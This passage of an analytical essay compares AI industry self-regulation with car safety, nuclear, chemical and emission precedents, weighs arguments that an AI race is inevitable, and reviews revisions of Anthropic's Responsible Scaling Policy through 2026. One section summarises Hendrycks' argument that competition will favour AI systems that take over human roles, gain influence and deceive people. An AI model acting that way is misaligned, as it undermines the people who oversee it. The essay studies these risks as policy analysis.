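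The industry as a whole saw its toxicity-weighted emissions fall by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because its name protected members from public pressure while non-members remained exposed. If so, the comparison understates the programme's benefit to the industry. They also consider whether members reported their emissions more fully from the start or had fewer easy improvements left to make. But none of these possibilities is direct evidence that the programme made its members cleaner.

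King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A company could gain respectability by joining even if it changed nothing, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had changed. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, so the association could do little about this. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate members and impose penalties.

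The association later moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research, in which the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping to improve the programme.

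### Emission rules and large markets

Vogel used histories of particular rules to explain how strict Californian rules spread, which he called the "California effect". Later researchers tested the idea statistically. In *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, Saikawa (2013) examined when 129 countries adopted vehicle emission standards over twenty years. She found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones, because they wanted to keep selling cars to countries with strict rules. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders* similarly reports that developing countries tended to have stricter standards if they exported more cars and parts to countries with strict standards.

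This effect seems to have limits. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking*, looked at the overall cost of controlling pollution in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". One plausible reason is that a large market can raise the standard of a product more easily than it can change how the product is made. A carmaker has to meet California's standard for every car it sells there, whereas a factory in another state can send its goods to California without meeting California's rules for factories.

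### How frontier AI compares

The table sets the four cases beside frontier AI.

| Case | Could outsiders measure safety? | Did one firm's accident hurt the others? | What happened to a firm that fell short? | Who stood behind the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | Yes | Little | It risked losing sales | Insurers, buyers and safety laws |
| INPO | Yes, through inspection | Yes, severely | It risked its insurance or a shutdown | A strong regulator |
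| Responsible Care | Emissions yes, most practices no | Yes, in reputation | Very little | A trade association |
| Vehicle emissions | Yes | Little | It could not sell the car | Large markets |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Yes, in reputation | Usually little | A few new laws |

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, much as the crash testers buy cars. The crash testers could check their ratings against thousands of real deaths, but nobody can check a test for catastrophic AI risk that way because no such catastrophe has happened. Like the carmakers that strengthened only one side of the car, a developer that trains a model to pass a known test may make it safer only in the situations the test covers, and outsiders would need new tests to find out.

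A study like King and Lenox's would be very hard to do on AI developers. It depended on a law that made every large factory report the same chemicals in the same way, and even then King and Lenox said that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Compulsory reports of AI incidents could begin a similar record if developers report the same kinds of event and governments publish the results.

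AI developers do share a reputation. The calls to slow down that followed the Hugging Face break-in concerned the whole industry, not just OpenAI. But the chemical companies also shared a reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect it by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. The nuclear operators stood to lose money as well as their reputation, but no law makes one AI developer pay for another's accident. If one did, developers would have a much stronger reason to inspect one another.

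On penalties, the safety frameworks look a lot like Responsible Care. Each developer sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every six and a half minutes at its late 2026 rate of sales. Embedded evaluators are closer to King and Lenox's informed outsiders, and METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic gives it some power to embarrass the company. But the United States has no AI regulator that could shut down a developer in response to an evaluator's report, as the nuclear commission could shut down a reactor.

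The European Union and California are both large enough markets to produce something like the California effect, but it may be weaker for software. A carmaker saves money by building one design for everyone, while an AI company can fairly cheaply offer different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic already does with Fable and Mythos. If the effect applies mainly to products, it will also have little influence on models that developers use only internally.

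### Whether AI customers reward safety

There is much less public evidence that customers value safety in AI than in cars. In a 2010 poll, 86 per cent of American drivers said safety was a very important consideration when buying a car. The best-known case for AI comes from early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days.

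The episode suggests that many people will reward a company for a stand they can easily understand, but it doesn't establish that they will reward protection against catastrophe. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and this didn't stop the surge. Downloading an app is free, and a chart position doesn't measure how many people stayed or paid. Some people may have downloaded Claude simply because they had just heard of it for the first time.

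The Defense Department, a much larger customer, reacted the other way. It cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified networks. Although OpenAI claims to have many of the same worries as Anthropic, the most immediate effect of the refusal was to create an opportunity for a competitor.

Businesses have good reasons to want a model that keeps their data private and doesn't make costly mistakes, so competition may improve privacy and reliability as quickly as it improved side airbags. Safeguards against biological weapons are more like pedestrian protection because they mainly protect people other than the buyer, and they have lost Anthropic customers.

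### When being first is worth more

An AI developer may fear that if it falls behind, it will never catch up, and this difference from all four cases matters more than any in the table. A carmaker that takes an extra three months to strengthen a door loses some sales but can win them back with its next model.

In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, a year's lead over two equally matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the main prize from 33 per cent to 55. At that rate, falling three months behind would lower its chance by about 5 percentage points. If the prize is worth 20 years of the developer's current profits, the delay costs it a year's profit on average. A safety reputation that raised profits by 10 per cent would take ten years to make up for that. The 20-year figure is invented, and a developer that expects a smaller prize would lose less, but customer preferences like those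 of car buyers could rarely outweigh a loss that large.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the 737 Max's limitations, which cost lives. Aviation has powerful regulators, skilled accident investigators and customers who care a great deal about crashes, so it meets most of the conditions that helped in the other industries. Those conditions were not enough to prevent this when Boeing badly feared falling behind. The article adds that the competitive tension is even greater in AI.

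The nuclear and chemical industries also each organised themselves only after a highly visible accident that the industry survived. The break-in at Hugging Face may be a similar warning, but a first serious accident with a far more capable system might leave less opportunity to learn.

A common rule removes much of the disadvantage of delay, because a developer that has to wait three months doesn't fall behind rivals that have to wait too. Emission standards worked this way for carmakers, since every company that wanted to sell in California had to meet the same limit. AI developers therefore have the most reason to want common rules for the precautions that take the most time, which competition is least likely to produce.

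## The argument that conflict between developers is unavoidable

Common rules would remove much of the disadvantage of being cautious, but people who think conflict is unavoidable expect that developers and governments will never agree on such rules, or will break them. They make five main arguments, some about companies and others about governments, and predict outcomes ranging from rushed safety tests to war.

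### "Someone else will build it"

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email. That December, Altman, Musk and several colleagues announced OpenAI.

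Altman's reasoning has three premises: somebody will build powerful AI whatever the founders do, Google will probably be first if the founders do nothing, and the founders would handle it better than Google. Only the first is about inevitability, and it concerns whether the technology arrives, not how fast or how safely. In the same email, Altman also promised to support regulation "aggressively", which would make little sense if he thought nothing could affect the outcome.

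The emails also show that acting on this belief led the founders, who had set out to make AI safer, to bid against Google for researchers within months. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, so he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and approved whatever it took to hire the best people. He later tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

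The effect of one developer's restraint depends on how much of its work others would replace. If a developer that does a fifth of all frontier research stops, and rivals replace three-quarters of that work, total research still falls by 5 per cent. The developer's choice would make no difference only if rivals replaced all of the work at once. Customers and researchers would probably move to the remaining companies, so replacement could be high, but in Gan's model the rivals slow down instead.

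Even if competitors took over all the work a company gave up, that would show only that one company can't slow the industry by itself. Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, points out that this is the usual reason for having collective rules, since no company can take over the work if the rule binds them all.

### Competition removes restrained developers

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander uses an ancient demon as a symbol for systems that people hate but can't leave. Suppose companies are competing for market share, and one finds that it can gain some by giving up something everyone values, such as time for testing. Companies that do the same grow, while those that refuse shrink or fail. Eventually all the survivors have made the sacrifice, so none has an advantage and all are worse off. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* collects the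 essay's main passages.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies a similar argument to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies and armies that let AI make more decisions to outcompete those that keep people in charge. He concludes that the systems that spread most will tend to be ones that take over human roles, gain influence and deceive people when deception is useful.

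Both arguments depend on how much a developer loses by being careful. If two developers start at equal size and one loses 5 per cent of its size relative to the other each year because it is careful, it still has 37 per cent of their combined business after ten years. If it loses 25 per cent a year instead, it has 19 per cent after five years. Competition should therefore remove precautions that cause large losses much faster than those that cause small ones.

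A company can also survive by dropping an expensive precaution, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. This strengthens the argument that conflict is unavoidable, because competition can eliminate a practice even if every company survives.

However, selection works most reliably with many competitors over many generations, and there are only about ten frontier developers. In such a small group, luck and the decisions of a few executives can matter more than a modest difference in costs. Competition can also promote some things people value, such as reliability when developers compete for customers. *Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, makes the general point that a process optimising for one thing need not destroy everything else.

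Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that assuming 95 per cent would leave much more room for decency. This answers the prisoner's dilemma better than it answers the argument from selection, since the slightly unselfish companies might be the ones that fail. It answers the selection argument only if customers, staff or governments reward companies for being less selfish.

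Neither Alexander nor Hendrycks says the outcome is certain. Alexander's argument applies where people coordinate too little. Hendrycks recommends designing AI systems with better motives, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Promises that rivals can't trust

Both sides lose lives and wealth in a war, so two rational governments should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting. Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to reach one.

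Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 0.7. Both are therefore better off with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than with fighting.

One reason they might miss such a deal is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. Before their war of 1904, Japan had a much better idea than Russia of how well the Japanese army would fight. Japan couldn't convince the Russians by announcing this, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to succeed. Russia therefore thought it was safe to refuse a compromise. An AI developer has a similar difficulty if it wants to prove that its unreleased model is dangerous enough that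 everyone should slow down, because the proof might help rivals copy the model.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which each side knows that the other will have a motive to break the deal later. This can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the two countries share a benefit worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 90 per cent of this year's. The whole series is then worth 10, and the winner of a war would take all of it.

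- If B fights now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 5 − *c* to it, where *c* is what the war costs B.
- If B waits a year, its chance falls to 40 per cent for good. A will then offer it no more than fighting would be worth, which is 4 − *c*.
- The most A can offer to keep the peace this year is the whole year's benefit, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(4 − *c*) = 4.6 − 0.9*c* to B.

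B does better by fighting now if the war costs it less than 4. But if its chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, peace could be worth as much as 5.05 − 0.9*c* to B, which is better than fighting whatever the war costs. Whether B should fight therefore depends on how large and how fast the shift is. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain all three commitment problems that Fearon describes.

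Recursive self-improvement could produce such a shift. A leading developer might promise to share its benefits or respect certain limits, but its rivals could not enforce the promise once it was far ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to claim that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers agree to work at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. For every month that it escapes notice, it pulls ahead by half a month of full-speed progress. If inspectors take a year to catch it, its lead is six months. An agreement is credible only if inspectors can catch a cheater before its lead is large enough to make punishment useless.

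Fearon's most extreme case is about striking first. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. In the earlier example, if A's chance of winning is 75 per cent when it attacks first and 45 per cent when B does, no deal can hold, because A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55.

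Fearon thinks the advantage of attacking first usually leaves fewer acceptable deals, and he doubts that it often removes them all. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated this advantage, they didn't reason that it ruled out every acceptable deal.

His article is also about governments, which, unlike American AI companies, have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. If Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't trust each other, Congress could pass a law that bound them both. No authority could do that for the United States and China, so the credibility problem is much harder to solve between countries than between companies in the same country.

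### Technology on a fixed path

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, take the inevitability view furthest. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

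They give three kinds of evidence:

- Different people often invent the same thing at almost the same time. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.
- Isolated societies arrive at similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, and officials who collected taxes.
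- Governments have failed to contain useful technologies. Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and the United States gave up its attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

They also address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could limit nuclear power because coal, gas and other fuels do the same job, and have held back from human cloning because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They claim that people can't permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

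Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor doesn't stop an invention. But nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray, so the telephone is weak evidence of what a rule for both of them would have done. The examples also include only things that people did invent, and nobody can list the useful inventions that never happened.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives counterexamples. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it for years before it was profitable. Even the current AI boom depended on choices that commercial pressure didn't force, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models.

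Drago also says the argument is impossible to disprove, because its supporters can always say that an abandoned technology wasn't important enough or that it will still be adopted later. This criticism is partly unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say what kind of advantage makes a technology unstoppable, and an observer could judge in advance whether a technology has it.

People who argue that conflict is unavoidable choose nuclear weapons as a true test of their view, and the result is mixed. Governments have never managed to abolish nuclear weapons. But only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Some of the countries that didn't build them relied on an ally's weapons, so they gave up less than it appears.

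Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay or regulate a technology, and this concession matters more for AI safety than anything else in their essay. Someone could accept that full automation will come eventually and still want the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes for. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they expect automation to do far more good than harm, which is a separate claim from inevitability. *Water above the ocean* argues that they offer no evidence for this claim, although they defend inevitability at length. Barnett and colleagues end by inviting engineers to help speed up the inevitable, which makes sense only if people can affect when it happens.

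### Rivalry with China

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known version of the argument from rivalry with China. Aschenbrenner argues that the first country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, so the Chinese government will race to build it and steal what it can. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and pull ahead within months. He expects the American government to take control of the leading AI projects before long, and if it does, a company's own safety policy will matter much less.

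Aschenbrenner doesn't think the result is fixed, however. He wants American developers to guard their secrets much better, so that the United States has a lead of perhaps two years instead of two months and can use some of that time for safety. He also suggests offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win.

His premise about China is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, but finds that many Americans already believe it is. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence.

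Experts also disagree about how decisive a lead would be. Rendall and colleagues report that some fear advanced AI could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or make a perfect missile defence possible. Fearon has replied that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead.

Rendall and colleagues still consider a race or a war a serious danger. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so two rivals may each think they are ahead and could win a war. In a crisis, even an unfounded fear of a surprise attack could lead a country to strike first.

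Chinese models have been measured at about seven months behind American ones, which limits how long American companies can delay on their own but leaves them some choice. A three-month delay by every American developer would use up part of the lead, while a year's delay could eliminate it.

Grace (2022) adds in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that, by the same argument, China has an opportunity. If the United States would like to slow down and keeps going only because it fears China, China could get a joint slowdown by proposing one.

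### Who believes that no choice matters

All these writers expect strong pressure to race, but they also think that people can still affect something important.

| Source of the argument | What it predicts | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Altman in 2015 | Somebody will build powerful AI | Who builds it first and under what rules |
| Alexander | Competition removes restraint where coordination is weak | How well people coordinate |
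| Hendrycks | Competition favours AI systems with harmful traits | The systems' motives and limits, and the institutions around them |
| Fearon | Agreements can fail when power shifts fast or strength is hidden | Whether someone can enforce an agreement |
| Barnett and colleagues | AI will automate all jobs | When this happens |
| Aschenbrenner | The United States and China will race | How big the American lead is and how the country uses it |

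Barnett and colleagues come closest to claiming full inevitability, but even they make an exception for timing. So even the best arguments for the claim that no choice matters don't fully support it.

Grace suggests how people get from "I can't prevent this" to "nothing I do will affect it". She thinks people discussing AI risk tend to treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited. They count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever, and call a law worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. She admits that this description may be unfair, but it does fit that step in the reasoning, which is a mistake even if a race is very likely.

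### How expecting a race can cause one

Grace also uses a game to show why the danger of AI changes the logic of an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building lowers the builder's payoff by 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. These payoffs make an ordinary arms race a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 and leaves nothing to take. The average results, with A's first, are:

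| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by matching the other, as in an assurance game. To see how far this depends on the 50 per cent chance of disaster, replace that figure with *d*. If B holds back, A gets 9 − 20*d* on average by building and 0 by holding back, so it builds only if *d* is below 45 per cent. If B builds, A gets −1 − 10*d* on average by building and −10 by holding back, so it builds if *d* is below 90 per cent.

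Both players build when the danger is below 45 per cent, and neither builds when it is above 90 per cent. In between, they may both build or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Grace stresses that such figures are invented, and that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building. If each player loses 100 in the disaster instead of 10, the middle range starts at about 8 per cent and still ends at 90. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms has a similar middle range.

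In this middle range, a race is possible but not certain, so the inevitability view is wrong about these contests. But believing it can cause a race. If B becomes convinced that A will race, B's best choice is to race too, which gives A a good reason to race.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race between countries is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it spreads fear, makes cooperation harder and may start such a race.

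Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, fewer than the United States, but the supposed "missile gap" had already helped to justify a large American build-up. The armed services also wanted more missiles, so it is hard to say how much of the build-up the mistaken belief caused.

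If the danger is low enough, or winning alone is valuable enough, developers' incentives will lead them to race even if they speak politely about each other.

Racing isn't always the best response to a rival that is certain to race. In another of Grace's models, players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed, uncontrolled AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half the value of a player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player does best by putting all its effort into safety, because this makes the rival's likely victory much less dangerous. Grace says the answer changes with the assumptions, and real developers may not share their safety work so easily.

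### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of human babies. In many of these cases, quite different countries adopted similar limits.

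Economic pressure can also be weak even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Grace presents her list as guesses, and Barnett and colleagues could reply that few of its entries promised anyone a quick and decisive advantage. Better tests are genetic engineering, which promised large commercial and scientific rewards, and biological weapons, which governments expected to have military benefits.

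### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

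No law required scientists to comply with the pause, but none is known to have broken it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

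Competition soon tested the rules. Three groups were trying to be first to make insulin with bacteria:

- A team at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA before the funder had certified it. The scientists later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.
- A Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain.
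- The new company Genentech and its partners used artificial DNA, which the rules treated much more leniently, and made human insulin first, in 1978.

Competitive pressure led one team to break a rule, but the rules still changed how all three groups worked. The rules also rewarded a method that officials considered less risky.

This counts against the claim that ambitious scientists will never hold back from valuable research. But the pause was short and the field was small. Its members knew one another, and most depended on public funding and wanted to publish their results. No company yet had billions of dollars at stake. Scientists also came to think the danger was smaller than they had feared, and the funder relaxed its rules within a few years. The case is therefore better evidence that frontier developers could agree to pause for a few months than that they could keep a pause going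 for years.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines and vaccines, employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons that used diseases such as plague and smallpox.

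In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the treaty.

A vaccine factory can look much like a biological weapons factory, so a country that had promised not to make these weapons could make them for almost 20 years and deny it. Governments that made a similar promise about AI would have the same credibility problem with data centres, unless they let inspectors see what the computers were doing.

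Still, the Soviet violation didn't lead to an arms race. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the United States didn't restart it even when it suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. Restraint was fairly easy for the United States, because it had nuclear weapons and many officials doubted that biological ones would be of much use. A government that believed superintelligence would decide a war would find restraint much harder.

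The Soviet violation was also partly due to mistaken expectations. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too. Inspections could have exposed the violation and given Soviet scientists evidence that the Americans had stopped.

### What would count against the inevitability view

If no developer's choices matter, then when one developer slows down, the others should make up for all the lost progress. The short delays of 2026 can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows how fast the others would have moved without them. A better test is possible with a pause of six months or more. Forecasters could record beforehand what they expect from each developer, and outside evaluators could confirm that the pause was real.

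On the inevitability view, if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, the other companies would speed up to take their place. This could be tested by comparing those companies' progress with what forecasters had expected. If they kept to their old pace or slowed down, that would be strong evidence against the view. The top score on Epoch AI's index would be a poor measure, because it would probably stay flat for some months while the others caught up.

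Agreements between developers allow a harder test of the claim that promises to limit development can't survive a shift in power. Suppose inspectors could see inside every participating company, and one company found a method that would put it far ahead if it cheated. If it kept to the agreed limits anyway, that would count against the claim. The claim would look much stronger if several well-inspected agreements collapsed as soon as one company gained a lead.

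People who say that restraint only delays the inevitable should say how long a delay would prove them wrong. If their view is consistent with even a 30-year delay, a developer can't use it to decide whether to slow down now.

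## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

No frontier developer has paused for six months, but Anthropic once promised to pause, with no limit on how long, if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing competition. The withdrawal looks like strong evidence for the inevitability view because Anthropic is the company that argues for a race to the top, although it also held back several times later that year without a pledge requiring it to.

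### The promise and its early revisions

In the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the promise to pause covered both development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI, explains that the promise had an exception from the start, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception a great deal. If even one other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic could in principle lower its safeguards instead of pausing, though it would then have to urge the American government to act.

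Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists other past changes that loosened the policy. The October 2024 version raised the longest gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. The same two versions also tightened the policy by adding thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps a state build weapons of mass destruction.

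The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter "level 3" safeguards, which include security against theft of the model's files. Before the revision, the only insiders the security standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Afterwards it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That is plausible, but because the company changed the standard a week before it had to meet it, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had corrected a mistake or weakened a requirement it was about to miss.

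### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table compares the new wording with the earlier wording that Williams and Freund quote.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The main promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Of the safeguards the whole industry needs: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
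| How rivals affect it | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic will delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or if all its competitors are safe |

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic promises to log all its critical development work and have AI check the logs for problems, to fund unconventional research on security, and to publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that each developer make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't steal or misuse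 them, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could get around the rules.

Anthropic describes the recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that if Anthropic does any less, it is by its own account doing too little to keep people safe. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

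Two new kinds of document partly replace the pledge. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must describe those rivals' models and safeguards, as well as its own efforts to seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve the report.

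### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 includes three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
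- **All competitors are safe.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises do not cover the case that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be safe, so neither promise would apply. If five competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only about one in three, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they had. Because OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic for most of 2026, the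 policy rarely if ever required Anthropic to delay.

The third promise puts the race to the top in writing by committing Anthropic to copy its rivals' better practices. But it covers only practices that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, and competition was already most likely to spread the practices that impose little burden.

In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. Version 3.1 also changed the definition of "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as expected without AI's help, and automation is plausibly a major cause of the speedup.

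By November the company may have been close to that point. Tech Trenches reports that METR, after more than two months inside Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On those figures, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That is less than a doubling, although the top of METR's range would be more than double. The comparison is rough because the policy's definition covers AI capabilities as a whole, not just performance on well-specified tasks.

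Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy that month. The article is weak evidence because it is an AI-written summary of the newspaper's headline and introduction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another updated threshold, for novel biological and chemical weapons, which wasn't among the April changes.

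### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan gave TIME the same reason, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

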